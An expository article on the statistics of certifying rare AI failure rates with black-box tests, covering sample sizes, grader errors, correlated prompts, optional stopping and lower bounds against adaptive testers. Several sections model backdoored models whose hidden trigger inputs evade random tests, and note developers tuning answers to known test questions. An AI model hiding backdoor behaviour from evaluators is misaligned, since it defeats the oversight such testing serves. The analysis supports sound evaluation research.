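# Why black-box sampling cannot certify low failure rates of AI models

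## What it means to certify a failure rate

An AI model's failure rate is the probability that it does something unacceptable when given an input of a specified kind. Developers and regulators would like to establish an upper bound on this rate before a model goes into use, and they usually try to do so by sending the model many inputs and counting the unacceptable outputs. This works well for common failures, but for rare ones it runs into mathematical limits that more careful testing cannot overcome.

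### The model, the inputs and the grader

A failure rate depends on a model, a distribution of inputs and a grader. The model takes an input, such as a chatbot prompt, and returns an output. The input distribution, D, assigns a probability to every possible input. For example, D could be last month's messages to a service, each equally likely to be selected. The grader is the rule, program or person that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, mention lists of forbidden words, trained classifiers and human moderators. A grader can also judge fairly complicated behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest making "the model writes buggy code" a precise event by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and checking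 whether the reply ends in a yes.

Suppose for now that the same input always produces the same output. Language models behave this way when the operator sets the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero. Every input then either fails or does not. Write F for the set of inputs that fail. The failure rate, μ, is the probability that D gives to F:

μ = Pr[x ∈ F], for an input x drawn from D.

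F depends only on the model and the grader, while μ also depends on D. F can be enormous while μ is tiny, because most strings are ones nobody will ever type.

Many chatbots run at a higher temperature and give different answers to the same prompt on different tries. Each prompt x then has its own probability of failing, p(x), which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call its elicitation probability. They found that many prompts have a p(x) that is small without being zero, even among jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that nearly always meet with a refusal. The failure rate becomes the average of p(x) over D:

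μ = E[p(x)], for an input x drawn from D.

Little else has to change when a program makes random choices. Those choices come from a string of random numbers, so we can treat the prompt and the string together as the input and let F be the set of pairs that fail. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) similarly uses a single joint distribution over prompts and responses.

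The average failure rate μ doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. A model that fails one time in a hundred on every prompt has μ = 0.01, and so does a model that fails every time on one prompt in a hundred. The difference matters to a user who has found a bad prompt, because the second model will fail on it every time. This is one reason to study the failure probability on a single fixed prompt, as Nazeri and colleagues do. *BEAVER* (2025) also does this, by bounding the probability that a model's response to a given prompt obeys a rule. In this case D puts all its weight on one prompt, and the only randomness is in the model's output.

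### Why one in a million can be too many

At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion queries a day fails about 1,000 times a day (10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10³). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025, which would mean about 2,600 failures a day at the same rate. To expect fewer than one failure a day from a billion daily queries, an operator needs μ below 10⁻⁹, and to expect fewer than one a year, below about 2.7 × 10⁻¹². These figures are averages, and they hold even when failures arrive in clusters, as long as the queries taken together look like D.

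Whether a thousand failures a day is tolerable depends on what the failures are. One in a million is an excellent rate for getting a date wrong, but if the chatbot gives out working instructions for a dangerous chemical, even a single failure can be catastrophic, as Jones and colleagues observe. Other industries set comparably low limits. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the example of aircraft flight control, where the permitted failure probability is 10⁻⁹ per working hour.

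Test sets for language models are far too small to measure such low failure rates directly. They typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues. If the failure rate μ is one in a million and a tester runs 1,000 random queries, the chance of seeing even one failure is about one in a thousand.

### Finding, estimating, forecasting, certifying

People who work on rare failures do four different things, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

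*Finding* a failure means producing an input on which the model fails. Most red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, has this aim. Such an input proves that F is not empty and helps a developer who wants to repair the model, but it tells us little about μ, since D may almost never produce that input. Known failures can together give a lower bound on the failure rate. Nazeri and colleagues explore the tree of possible answers to a prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The true probability of a harmful answer is at least this sum, however poor the search. A safety claim needs an upper bound, though, and the unexplored branches might also be harmful.

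*Estimating* μ means producing a number close to it. After n random tests, the obvious estimate is the fraction that failed. Wu and Hilton point out that if μ is far below 1/n, this fraction is almost always zero, so we can't use it to tell whether μ is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Better estimators exist, and researchers judge them by their typical error on the models and behaviours they have tried.

*Forecasting* μ, or the failures that will follow from it, means extrapolating to a scale nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues might start with 100 jailbreaks that all failed and predict whether any of 10,000 more from the same source will succeed. They measure p(x) on the small set, look at how the highest values grow as the set grows, and extend the trend. The forecast assumes that the worst prompts in a large set continue the pattern of the worst prompts in a small one. They acknowledge that the small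 set may not capture the extreme tail.

*Certifying* a failure rate μ means accepting the claim that μ is at most ε, using a procedure that accepts wrongly with probability at most α, whatever the model. The limit ε and the accepted chance of error α are chosen beforehand, and n is the number of tests. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, gives a typical claim that, on a stated distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm, the response is safe with probability at least 0.99, so ε = 0.01. The tester draws prompts independently from the distribution, counts the safe responses, and uses the count to compute a range that contains the true probability with, say, 95% confidence. The standard formula for this range, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, guarantees at least that confidence whatever the true probability is. It requires independent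 draws but assumes nothing about how the model works.

A certificate of a model's failure rate must hold whatever the model is. Imagine an inspector who approves every model without running a single test. If 99 models in 100 are fine, the inspector is right 99% of the time, but the approvals are worthless because the bad model gets one too. People want a certificate when they don't know which sort of model they have, and a guarantee that covers only typical models helps only someone who already knows that their model is typical. That is hard to know when failures are rare, because a model that misbehaves on one odd phrase looks typical on every ordinary prompt. An estimate or a forecast doesn't need to hold for every model, because one that is usually close still helps a developer compare two versions of a model or decide where to look next.

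Levy and Perl's own proposal shows how easily the guarantee is lost. They want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs. A statistical tool called RoMA then computes an upper bound on the failure rate without access to the model's internals. For an image classifier, RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records the model's confidence in its highest-ranked wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to those scores and estimates the probability of failure from the tail, which lets it estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting failures.

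RoMA's bound holds only for models whose scores follow a normal curve. RoMA tests for normality and can rescale scores that fail, but both steps use only the sampled scores. If the model has a separate cluster of failures that no sample hit, the scores can pass the test while the bound is badly wrong. Levy and Perl name this assumption as the method's primary limitation. They also report that on networks of about 300 neurons, where an exact count is feasible, RoMA came within 1% of the true probability. That is good evidence for RoMA as an estimator on networks of that kind, but it does not make the result a certificate in the sense used here.

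### What the tester can see

A tester with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs, but not the weights or code. Someone who uses a chatbot through its website has this kind of access. The tester can draw inputs at random from D or write them deliberately. A tester with white-box access can also read the weights and intermediate computations, as can someone who downloads an openly published model and runs it at home.

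The vocabulary for access between black-box and white-box is unsettled. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for a company that deploys another firm's model and has the logs and system prompts but none of the internals. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" could mean either. The distinction also affects which results a tester can reproduce. Nazeri and colleagues need the next-word probabilities to compute their floor, so a tester who sees only text could not reproduce it.

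Casper and colleagues argue that black-box methods are unreliable for failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). They add that a developer who knows the test questions in advance can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Random tests are therefore evidence only if the developer could not see them before finalising the model.

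### Confidence, completeness and soundness

A certificate's confidence level, 1 − α, describes the procedure that issues it. If α = 0.05 and 100 models with failure rates above ε are tested, the procedure will certify at most five of them on average. The share of certificates that are false can still be higher than 5%. If every model tested has a failure rate above ε, every certificate issued is false, even though the procedure meets its 95% confidence level.

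A model's developer usually knows the most about it, but also wants the certificate. Theoretical computer science has a standard description of this situation, in which a verifier with limited resources checks a claim made by a better-informed but untrusted prover. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025) describe a verifier with little data and a prover with plenty. Chiesa and Gur (2017) began the study of such proofs for claims about probability distributions in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*. They require the proofs to have two properties, which also apply to claims about failure rates.

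Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true and honestly supported claim with high probability. For example, a developer whose model never fails, and who supplies everything the verifier asks for, nearly always gets the certificate. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with low probability, whatever the party making the claim does. For example, a developer whose model fails at twice the permitted rate gets the certificate with probability at most α, even after doctoring the supporting evidence.

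Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier who rejects every model is perfectly sound and one who accepts every model is perfectly complete. A finite number of random tests cannot reliably distinguish a μ slightly below ε from one slightly above it, so a workable procedure leaves a margin. It is designed to accept models with μ well below ε and reject those with μ above ε, but it may accept or reject models just below ε. Chiesa and Gur similarly require rejection only when the distribution is far from having the claimed property.

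A guarantee that holds "however the other side behaves" can also be stronger or weaker. Chiesa and Gur allow the prover unlimited computing power. In *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, Herman and Rothblum (2024) require soundness only against cheating provers that run in feasible time, and they rely on a standard cryptographic assumption to get it. In exchange, their protocol covers a much wider class of claims.

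### Relative to D and to the grader

A certificate applies to a model and a prompt distribution D together. If D changes, μ can change even though F does not. A prompt with a probability of one in a billion in last month's traffic has a probability of one for a user who has just copied it from a forum. Small changes in prompts can matter too. Levy and Perl cite findings that leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor changes in syntax. Jones and colleagues have to assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that beta-test data can help close the gap between the two, but not when usage shifts over time.

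A certified failure rate depends just as much on the grader. In some experiments, Jones and colleagues count an answer as useful to a would-be poisoner if it contains a certain keyword. Under that rule, a refusal that mentions the word counts as a failure, and instructions that avoid it count as safe. The rule may be adequate for studying trends, but a certificate based on it would include its mistakes. Suppose a grader misses one kind of harmful answer that turns up once in 10,000 queries. A tester could then certify ε = one in a million without any statistical error while the real rate of harm was at least a hundred times higher. One response is to certify the grader too, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* aims to do. Its guarantee comes from a sample of prompt–response pairs, so it applies only to the distribution those pairs were drawn from.

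Suppose everyone has agreed on D, the grader, ε and α. With random tests and black-box access, the number of tests needed for a certificate grows in proportion to 1/ε. At the failure rates that matter to a large service, that means millions or billions of tests. The remaining questions are exactly how many tests a certificate needs and what kind of extra access would change that number.

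## Theorems on random tests: why a bound of ε costs about 1/ε samples

The simplest way to certify a model is to draw n inputs independently from D, run the model on each, and issue the certificate only if it never fails. A model with failure rate μ passes one such test with probability 1 − μ and all n with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. When μ is small, this probability stays high even after many tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives figures for 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A model that fails one time in a thousand would pass all 520 independent tests 59% of the time, and one that fails one time in ten thousand would pass them all 95% of the time.

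To keep the chance of a wrong certificate at or below α, the tester needs n large enough that (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α. Models with rates above ε are even less likely to pass, so it is enough to guard against a model at ε itself. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/α) / ε.

At 95% confidence α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε clean tests.

### Why no other rule does better

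A cleverer rule for reading the same results might seem to need fewer tests. Let the tester use any rule at all, even one that involves tossing coins, and let c be the probability that it accepts a flawless model. A flawless model always produces n passes, so c is also the probability that the tester accepts after seeing n passes. A model with failure rate ε produces the same record with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the tester then accepts it with probability c. The bad model therefore gets its certificate with probability at least c(1 − ε)ⁿ. If that is to be no more than α, then

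n ≥ ln(c/α) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(c/α) / ε.

With c = 1 this is the number we already had, so no tester who always accepts a flawless model can use fewer tests than the plain rule. Giving up some completeness saves little. A tester who rejects half of all flawless models at random still needs 2.3/ε tests, compared with 3/ε.

This argument uses only passes and fails, but the bound also holds for a tester who reads the outputs and may notice near misses. Suppose a flawless model has a twin that gives the same outputs except on a set F of inputs with probability ε, where it fails. Unless one of the n draws lands in F, the tester sees what the flawless model would have produced. All n draws miss F with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a tester who always accepts the flawless model accepts the twin with at least that probability. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves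 more generally that if the probability of every event in a single random test differs by at most ε between two models, then the probability of every event in n independent tests differs by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A certificate has to hold for any model, including the twin, even if real failures usually come with near misses. The twin also resembles a real case, since a model with a backdoor is roughly this twin. Ruling out the twin requires evidence other than the outputs on random inputs.

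### The number of tests in practice

The table gives the number of clean tests needed for each limit, and how long the tests in the 95% column would take at 100 per second.

| Limit ε | Tests, 95% confidence | Tests, 99% confidence | Time at 100 tests a second (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 3 seconds |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 30 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 50 minutes |
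| 10⁻⁶ | 3.00 million | 4.61 million | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30.0 million | 46.1 million | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 461 million | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.00 billion | 4.61 billion | 347 days |

Srivastava lists 2,996 and 4,606 tests for ε = 0.001, slightly more than the table, and describes them as required, but the proof shows only that they are sufficient. A model with a failure rate of exactly ε has a 37% chance of passing 1/ε tests without a failure, even though Srivastava shows that the first failure takes 1/ε tests on average.

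For a service with a steady flow of queries, certifying an average of at most one failure a day means setting ε to one divided by the number of queries per day, so the 3/ε samples required equal three days' worth of traffic. Certifying an average of at most one failure a year takes three years' worth, regardless of the service's size.

The same formula also gives a bound from tests already run. If n independent tests produce no failures, then at 95% confidence μ is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces its formal statement to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is common in medicine, where small trials often end with no serious side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a general formula to clinicians because it also works at other confidence levels (for 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6). Kaur applies the rule to AI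 test sets, where zero harmful answers to 520 prompts bounds the rate at 0.57%, or one in 174, and zero in 2,100 bounds it at one in 701. These bounds apply only to the distribution the prompts came from.

The formula also has a long history in software testing. Hamlet (1985) quotes it for ordinary programs in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, where 45 tests without a failure give 90% confidence that the program works at least 95% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) gets the same number for the software that controls a simulated walking robot. Hamlet thought 45 was far too low, and that the number should grow with the size of the program and its range of inputs.

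I think the low number is less strange than it looks, because random tests soon catch a program that fails one time in twenty. Size doesn't affect the number because μ depends only on how often a random input lands in F.

 

Hamlet also objected that many programs consist of special cases, so good behaviour in one part is no evidence about a part that users seldom reach. That is true, but the formula doesn't assume that different parts behave alike. A part that D reaches once in ten million draws can add at most 10⁻⁷ to μ, even if it fails every time. A certificate that μ is below 10⁻⁶ could still be correct in that case, so it gives no assurance to the people who use that part.

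### Observed failures and the cost to good models

If failures do turn up, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest μ at which seeing so few would still have probability α. When failures are rare, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean nμ, so the chance of seeing at most one is (1 + nμ)e^(−nμ). This falls to 5% when nμ = 4.74, so the 95% bound is about 4.74/n after one failure. After two, it is about 6.30/n. To certify a failure rate of at most one in a million, a tester needs 3.00 million tests with no failures, 4.74 million with one, or 6.30 million with two. *CORE-RL* notes that the required number rises rapidly as the observed fraction of failures approaches the limit.

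The bound also jumps when a test fails, as Nazeri and colleagues point out. After 3 million tests without a failure, the bound is one in a million, and a single failure on the next test raises it to 1.58 in a million.

Such a test often rejects models that meet the bound. With 3/ε samples and no failures allowed, a model whose true failure rate is ε/10 passes about 74% of the time (e^(−0.3)), and one at ε/2 passes about 22% of the time (e^(−1.5)), though both rates are below ε. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model needs a true failure rate about 58 times lower than ε.

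A tester can pass good models more often by running more tests and allowing some failures, provided the plan is fixed beforehand. With 4.74/ε tests and one failure allowed, a model with a failure rate of ε/10 passes 92% of the time. Models closer to the limit need many more tests. To pass a model with a failure rate of ε/2 nine times in ten, the tester needs about 25.5/ε tests, with up to 17 failures allowed. For a limit of one in a million, that is about 25.5 million tests.

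### Estimating the rate is no cheaper

A developer might not need a certificate and might only want to know roughly what μ is. Plain sampling is expensive for this too. Score each test 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The score has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ), so the average of n scores has variance μ(1 − μ)/n. Its typical error, as a fraction of μ, is

√((1 − μ) / (nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ).

Estimating μ with a typical relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. The expected number of failures in n tests is nμ, so seeing that many requires about 100/μ tests.

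*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows that (1 − μ)/(μδr²) tests are enough to estimate an event's probability μ to within a fraction r of its value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10% accuracy with 95% probability, that is about 2,000/μ tests. This figure comes from a crude inequality, and a normal approximation lowers it to about 384/μ, but no refinement removes the 1/μ factor. The paper's Proposition 1 concerns events whose probability shrinks exponentially as some threshold rises. If the number of tests grows only polynomially with that threshold, the probability that the estimate's relative error exceeds any fixed fraction below 100% tends to one.

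If a model fails one time in a million, the estimated failure rate from 1,000 tests will almost always be zero. If the model fails even one of those tests, the estimate will be at least 1,000 times the true rate.

Comparing two models is harder still. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a model that sometimes writes insecure code with a version trained further on secure examples. A small number of tests gave only upper limits on the two failure rates, so it was unclear whether the training had helped. It took a much larger run to show that it had. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model, while certifying a failure rate below 1% takes 299. Detecting a halving from one in a million would take about 37 million tests per model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026)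 gives the number of samples that uniform sampling requires as a reason to look for methods that exploit patterns in where failures occur.

### When the grader makes mistakes

These counts assume a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the grader misses a fraction m of failures. It then flags failures at a rate of only (1 − m)μ, and a run of n tests with no flags bounds that smaller rate. The bound on μ itself becomes

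μ ≤ 3 / ((1 − m)n).

A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound, and one that misses 90% multiplies it by ten. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

To use this correction, the tester needs an upper limit on m, and measuring m requires failures to test the grader on. Three million random outputs from a model that fails one time in a million contain only about three failures. In practice the tester would have to collect failures some other way, perhaps by red-teaming, and hope that the grader misses naturally occurring failures no more often than it misses the collected ones.

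A grader can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags a fraction a of acceptable outputs, it flags outputs from a model at the limit ε at a rate of a + (1 − m − a)ε. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this formula to build a certification test for models graded by other language models. They estimate the grader's two error rates from a small set of human-labelled outputs, then tighten the threshold to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. One of their simulations uses 100 human labels, 10,000 machine labels and a permitted failure rate of 25%. They acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

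At very low limits, false alarms far outnumber the real failures that the grader flags. Suppose ε = 10⁻⁶, the grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, and m = 0.1. The grader then flags a flawless model's outputs at a rate of 0.01 and those of a model at the limit at a rate of 0.01000089. Telling these rates apart at 95% confidence takes about 34 billion tests instead of 3 million, and even then the flawless model passes only half the time. The tester would also have to know the false-alarm rate to within a small fraction of one in a million.

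The solution is to have people review every flagged output. In a run of 3 million tests, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 30,000 reviews, which is tedious but possible. If the reviewers reliably clear the false alarms, only missed failures affect the bound, and m includes any failures that the reviewers miss.

### When the tests are not independent

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the tester draws the inputs independently. The failures themselves can be clustered. Even if every failure concerns one obscure drug, each fresh draw from D still hits a failure with probability μ.

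A test set with many versions of the same few prompts can give a much weaker bound than the same number of independent prompts. If a tester writes 520 prompts from 26 templates, 20 to a template, and the model treats all versions of a template alike, the tester has in effect run 26 tests. Even if the templates were random draws, zero failures would bound the failure rate at about 11%, rather than the 0.57% that 520 independent prompts would give.

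For milder cases, Kaur suggests a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With b = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the effective size of a test set is only 29% of its nominal size. Kaur warns that this is an approximation. When failures are rare, a run may contain none, and it then gives no information about how failures cluster, so the tester has to get ρ from another source.

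Repeated answers to the same prompt raise the same issue. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 of the prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. These figures support a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts, but the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated from them. For certifying μ, five responses to one prompt are never more informative than single responses to five new prompts, and if each prompt either always fails or never does, they are only as informative as one response. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) cautions that a language model's responses are not always independent.

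Sampling at regular intervals can also mislead. Hamlet imagines a factory where parts arrive in batches of ten and the last part in each batch is damaged. An inspector who checks every tenth appliance will find that all or none of them fail, depending on where the count began. The failure rate must also stay constant during the test. STAT T&E COE (2013), in guidance on testing equipment for a required time between failures, lists independence and a constant failure rate as the major assumptions behind its version of the rule. If a developer updates a chatbot halfway through 3 million tests, the tester has 1.5 million tests of each version.

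### Stopping early and trying again

The 5% risk applies to the whole testing plan, including the rule for when to stop. A tester who planned 3/ε tests can stop at the first failure without raising that risk, because a failure already rules out the certificate under the plan. But stopping halfway because no test has failed yet supports only the weaker bound of 2ε.

A tester is more tempted to keep going after a failure, and doing so raises the chance of a wrong certificate. Suppose the tester runs 3.00/ε tests and certifies the model if there are no failures. After one failure, the tester continues to 4.74/ε tests and certifies if there are no more. After two, the tester continues to 6.30/ε and applies the same rule. Each bound is correct at 95% if the number of tests is fixed in advance. But a model whose failure rate is exactly ε now has three chances to pass, so its total chance of passing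 rises from 5% to 7.6% with the first extension and to 9.4% with the second. With no limit on the number of extensions, a model whose failure rate is barely above ε will almost certainly be certified eventually.

*CORE-RL* recommends extending a test only while certification still looks feasible. This saves tests on models that are unlikely to be certified, but each extra look at the results adds a chance of certifying a bad model by luck. One safe way to correct for this is to divide α, the allowed probability of a false certificate, among the looks. With α = 5% split equally among three planned looks, certification at the first look takes 4.09/ε tests without a failure, instead of 3/ε.

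Rerunning the whole test until it comes out clean is worse. A model at the limit passes each run 5% of the time, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. Similarly, a developer who submits 20 different models, all at the limit, and publishes only the successes has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Kaur recommends that testers register their sampling plan and decision criteria in advance, which would make discarded runs easier to spot.

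A tester can also rerun a single prompt, and the model's answers may vary. A failure still counts toward μ if the next answer is fine, because μ includes minority answers. Discarding the failure lowers the count without making the model safer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. They agreed 92.5% of the time, so for some prompts a single answer can differ from the majority verdict.

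If the developer repairs the model after a failure, the old tests no longer count towards the new certificate, because the repair was a response to them. The tester must draw a fresh random sample for the repaired model, and each round brings another chance of a false pass. A tester who wants to keep the overall risk at 5% over up to five rounds can allow 1% per round, which requires 4.6/ε tests with no failures each time.

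## Theorems on chosen tests: when searching for failures beats random sampling

Testers rarely rely on random inputs alone. A red-teamer who gets a suspicious answer to one prompt writes similar prompts until the model fails. The 3/ε rule doesn't cover this kind of testing, because its proof assumes that every input is drawn at random from D. A tester who chooses the inputs may do better than random sampling, depending on what the tester knows about where the failures lie.

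### Failures scattered at random

The proof for random tests compared a flawless model with an otherwise identical one that fails on a fixed set F. A tester who can choose inputs might pick them from F, so the proof for chosen tests has to make F unpredictable. It does this by putting each possible input in F independently with probability ε. The failing model gives an unacceptable output on every input in F and the same output as the flawless model on all others.

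Now let the tester pick n different inputs by any method, including one where each choice depends on all the earlier outputs. The flawless model's outputs don't depend on the coins, so when the tester runs it, the choice of inputs doesn't depend on F. The chance that all n inputs miss F is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ. When they all miss, the failing model would have given the same outputs, and the tester would have made the same choices and reached the same verdict. A tester who always accepts the flawless model thus accepts the failing one with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, as with random tests. Adaptive search doesn't help, because a pass on one input gives no information about any other.

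The coins set only the average value of the failure rate μ. If μ falls below ε, accepting the model is not a mistake, so the proof needs a chance of heads slightly above ε. *Strong Testability of Full Quartet Consistency with Polynomial Query Bounds* (2026) uses the same step for a different problem, checking whether the relationships among every four items in a set fit a single tree. Its proof alters each relationship with probability (1 + γ)ε, where γ is the slack. For an AI model, the slack can be tiny. If D is uniform over 10¹⁸ inputs and ε is one in a million, μ typically differs from its average by about a millionth of that average.

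The argument fails if D puts much of its weight on a few inputs. Suppose a model always gives the same output to the same prompt, and the 100,000 most common prompts make up 40% of a service's traffic. The tester can run each of those once. If they all pass, failures can come only from the other 60%, and 1.8 million random tests on that part without a failure bound the overall rate at one in a million. That makes 1.9 million tests in total instead of 3 million. The tester has to know D to do this, but doesn't have to assume anything about where the model fails.

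Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, found a similar limit on testing whether a learning algorithm is stable, meaning that leaving one example out of its training data rarely changes a prediction by much. Their tester can choose each training set after seeing earlier results and can examine the trained models, but can't read the algorithm's code. Their theorem implies that the tester needs at least 298 full-sized training runs to certify at 95% confidence that large changes happen at most 1% of the time, if the test must also accept every perfectly stable algorithm. This number comes from the same formula that gives 299 tests for a failure rate of 1%. They conclude that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that is valid for every algorithm.

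### Simple models with hidden failures

No model could store a separate coin toss for every possible prompt. Srivastava gets the same effect with a hash function, a formula that turns each input into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. An input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The formula is a polynomial with n random coefficients, and its values at any n different inputs behave like independent random numbers. To withstand 3 million chosen tests, the polynomial needs 3 million coefficients, far fewer than the billions of weights in a large language model.

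Srivastava's theorem concerns the error of an estimate. Score the harm in each output from 0 to 1, and call this the loss. Let L be the gap between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs. However an evaluator chooses n tests and then estimates the model's average loss in use, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − nε).

The chance that any of the n tests hits a trigger is at most nε. If none does, the evaluator can't tell the safe model from the unsafe one, and their average losses differ by εL. With ε at one in a million, L = 1 and 100,000 tests, the lower bound on the evaluator's error is 2.25 × 10⁻⁷. That is 22.5% of the quantity to estimate, which is 10⁻⁶ for the unsafe model. The theorem depends on Srivastava's assumption that the evaluator has no access to the distribution of inputs in use. If every user sent the same prompt,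 an evaluator who knew that could find the model's average loss with one test.

Failures don't have to be scattered to be hard to find. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, put them all in one unbroken run of inputs. They study Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, and number the possible inputs from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1, where b is the number of input bits. A circuit that fails only between two secret limits needs just two comparisons, so even a small circuit can do it. The tester's task is to count the failing inputs to within M. Wu and colleagues prove that no method using n tests, adaptive or not, can do this for every such circuit with probability at least 2/3 if

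n(2M + 1) ≤ 2ᵇ/4.

For 64-bit inputs and M equal to one trillion, this means no method using 2.3 million tests or fewer can reliably distinguish a flawless circuit from one that fails on two trillion inputs, or about one input in nine million.

128 well-chosen tests are generally not enough to find the two secret limits, even though the limits take only 128 bits to write down. They would be enough if each result halved the number of possibilities. But almost every test passes no matter where the failing run is, so each pass rules out very few possibilities. A tester who hit the run once could then find both ends quickly, so most of the tests go into getting that first hit.

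### When one test is enough

If we know that the failures form a single interval, we need somewhat fewer tests. When D is uniform, about 1/ε evenly spaced tests are certain to hit any interval longer than ε, while random sampling needs 3/ε tests for 95% confidence. If we also know where one end of the interval lies, we can skip almost all of these tests.

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is known to fail on exactly those above some unknown threshold t. The failure rate μ is then 1 − t. Test the model once, at 1 − ε. If it passes, t is at least 1 − ε, so μ is at most ε. With ε set to one in a million, this single test certifies the rate with no chance of error, while random sampling needs about 3 million passing tests to certify it with 95% confidence. A tester can also estimate μ to within one in a million in 20 tests, by halving the range that could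 contain t each time.

This result depends on the assumption, which black-box tests can't check. If a model also fails on a scattered set of inputs below t, with total probability 2ε, it will almost certainly still pass the test at 1 − ε. To show that such extra failures have a total probability of at most ε, the tester would need about 3/ε tests without a failure, which the assumption was meant to make unnecessary. The assumption therefore has to be justified by other knowledge of the system. An engineer might read the code and see that it compares one number with a fixed limit, or might know from physics that a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. It is hard to think of a similar ordering for a chatbot's prompts.

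General lower bounds have to exclude cases like this. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) gives a lower bound for testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. The bound assumes a limit on how much any single query can reveal about whether the system is reliable, and the test at 1 − ε exceeds that limit.

Wu and colleagues give another example where a few tests are enough. A parity function reports whether the number of ones among certain bits of the input is odd. Suppose a tester knows that the model's failures follow some parity function, but not which bits it uses. If it uses no bits, the model never fails. Otherwise, the model fails on exactly half of all inputs. Five random tests distinguish the two cases, since a failing model passes all five with probability 1/32, or about 3%. So few tests are enough because no model in this family has a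 low but nonzero failure rate.

### Testing on one distribution and using another

Failures can also be rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then driven only in a snowy region. Another is a chatbot tested mostly on civil prompts whose users often write abusively. Let ε now be the highest probability the trigger can have in testing, and δ the lowest it can have in use. Compare a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on the trigger. For any way of estimating the average loss in use from n random tests, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

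(δL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Here (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that the trigger never comes up in testing, and δL is the smallest possible difference between the two models' losses in use. Suppose snow appears in one test in 10,000, the car always fails in snow, and its owner drives in snow on every trip. After 1,000 tests the bound is about 0.23, with loss measured from 0 to 1. The 4 in the formula could be a 2, because if the trigger never comes up, the safest guess is halfway between the two models' losses, and that guess is wrong by half the difference whichever model is the real one.

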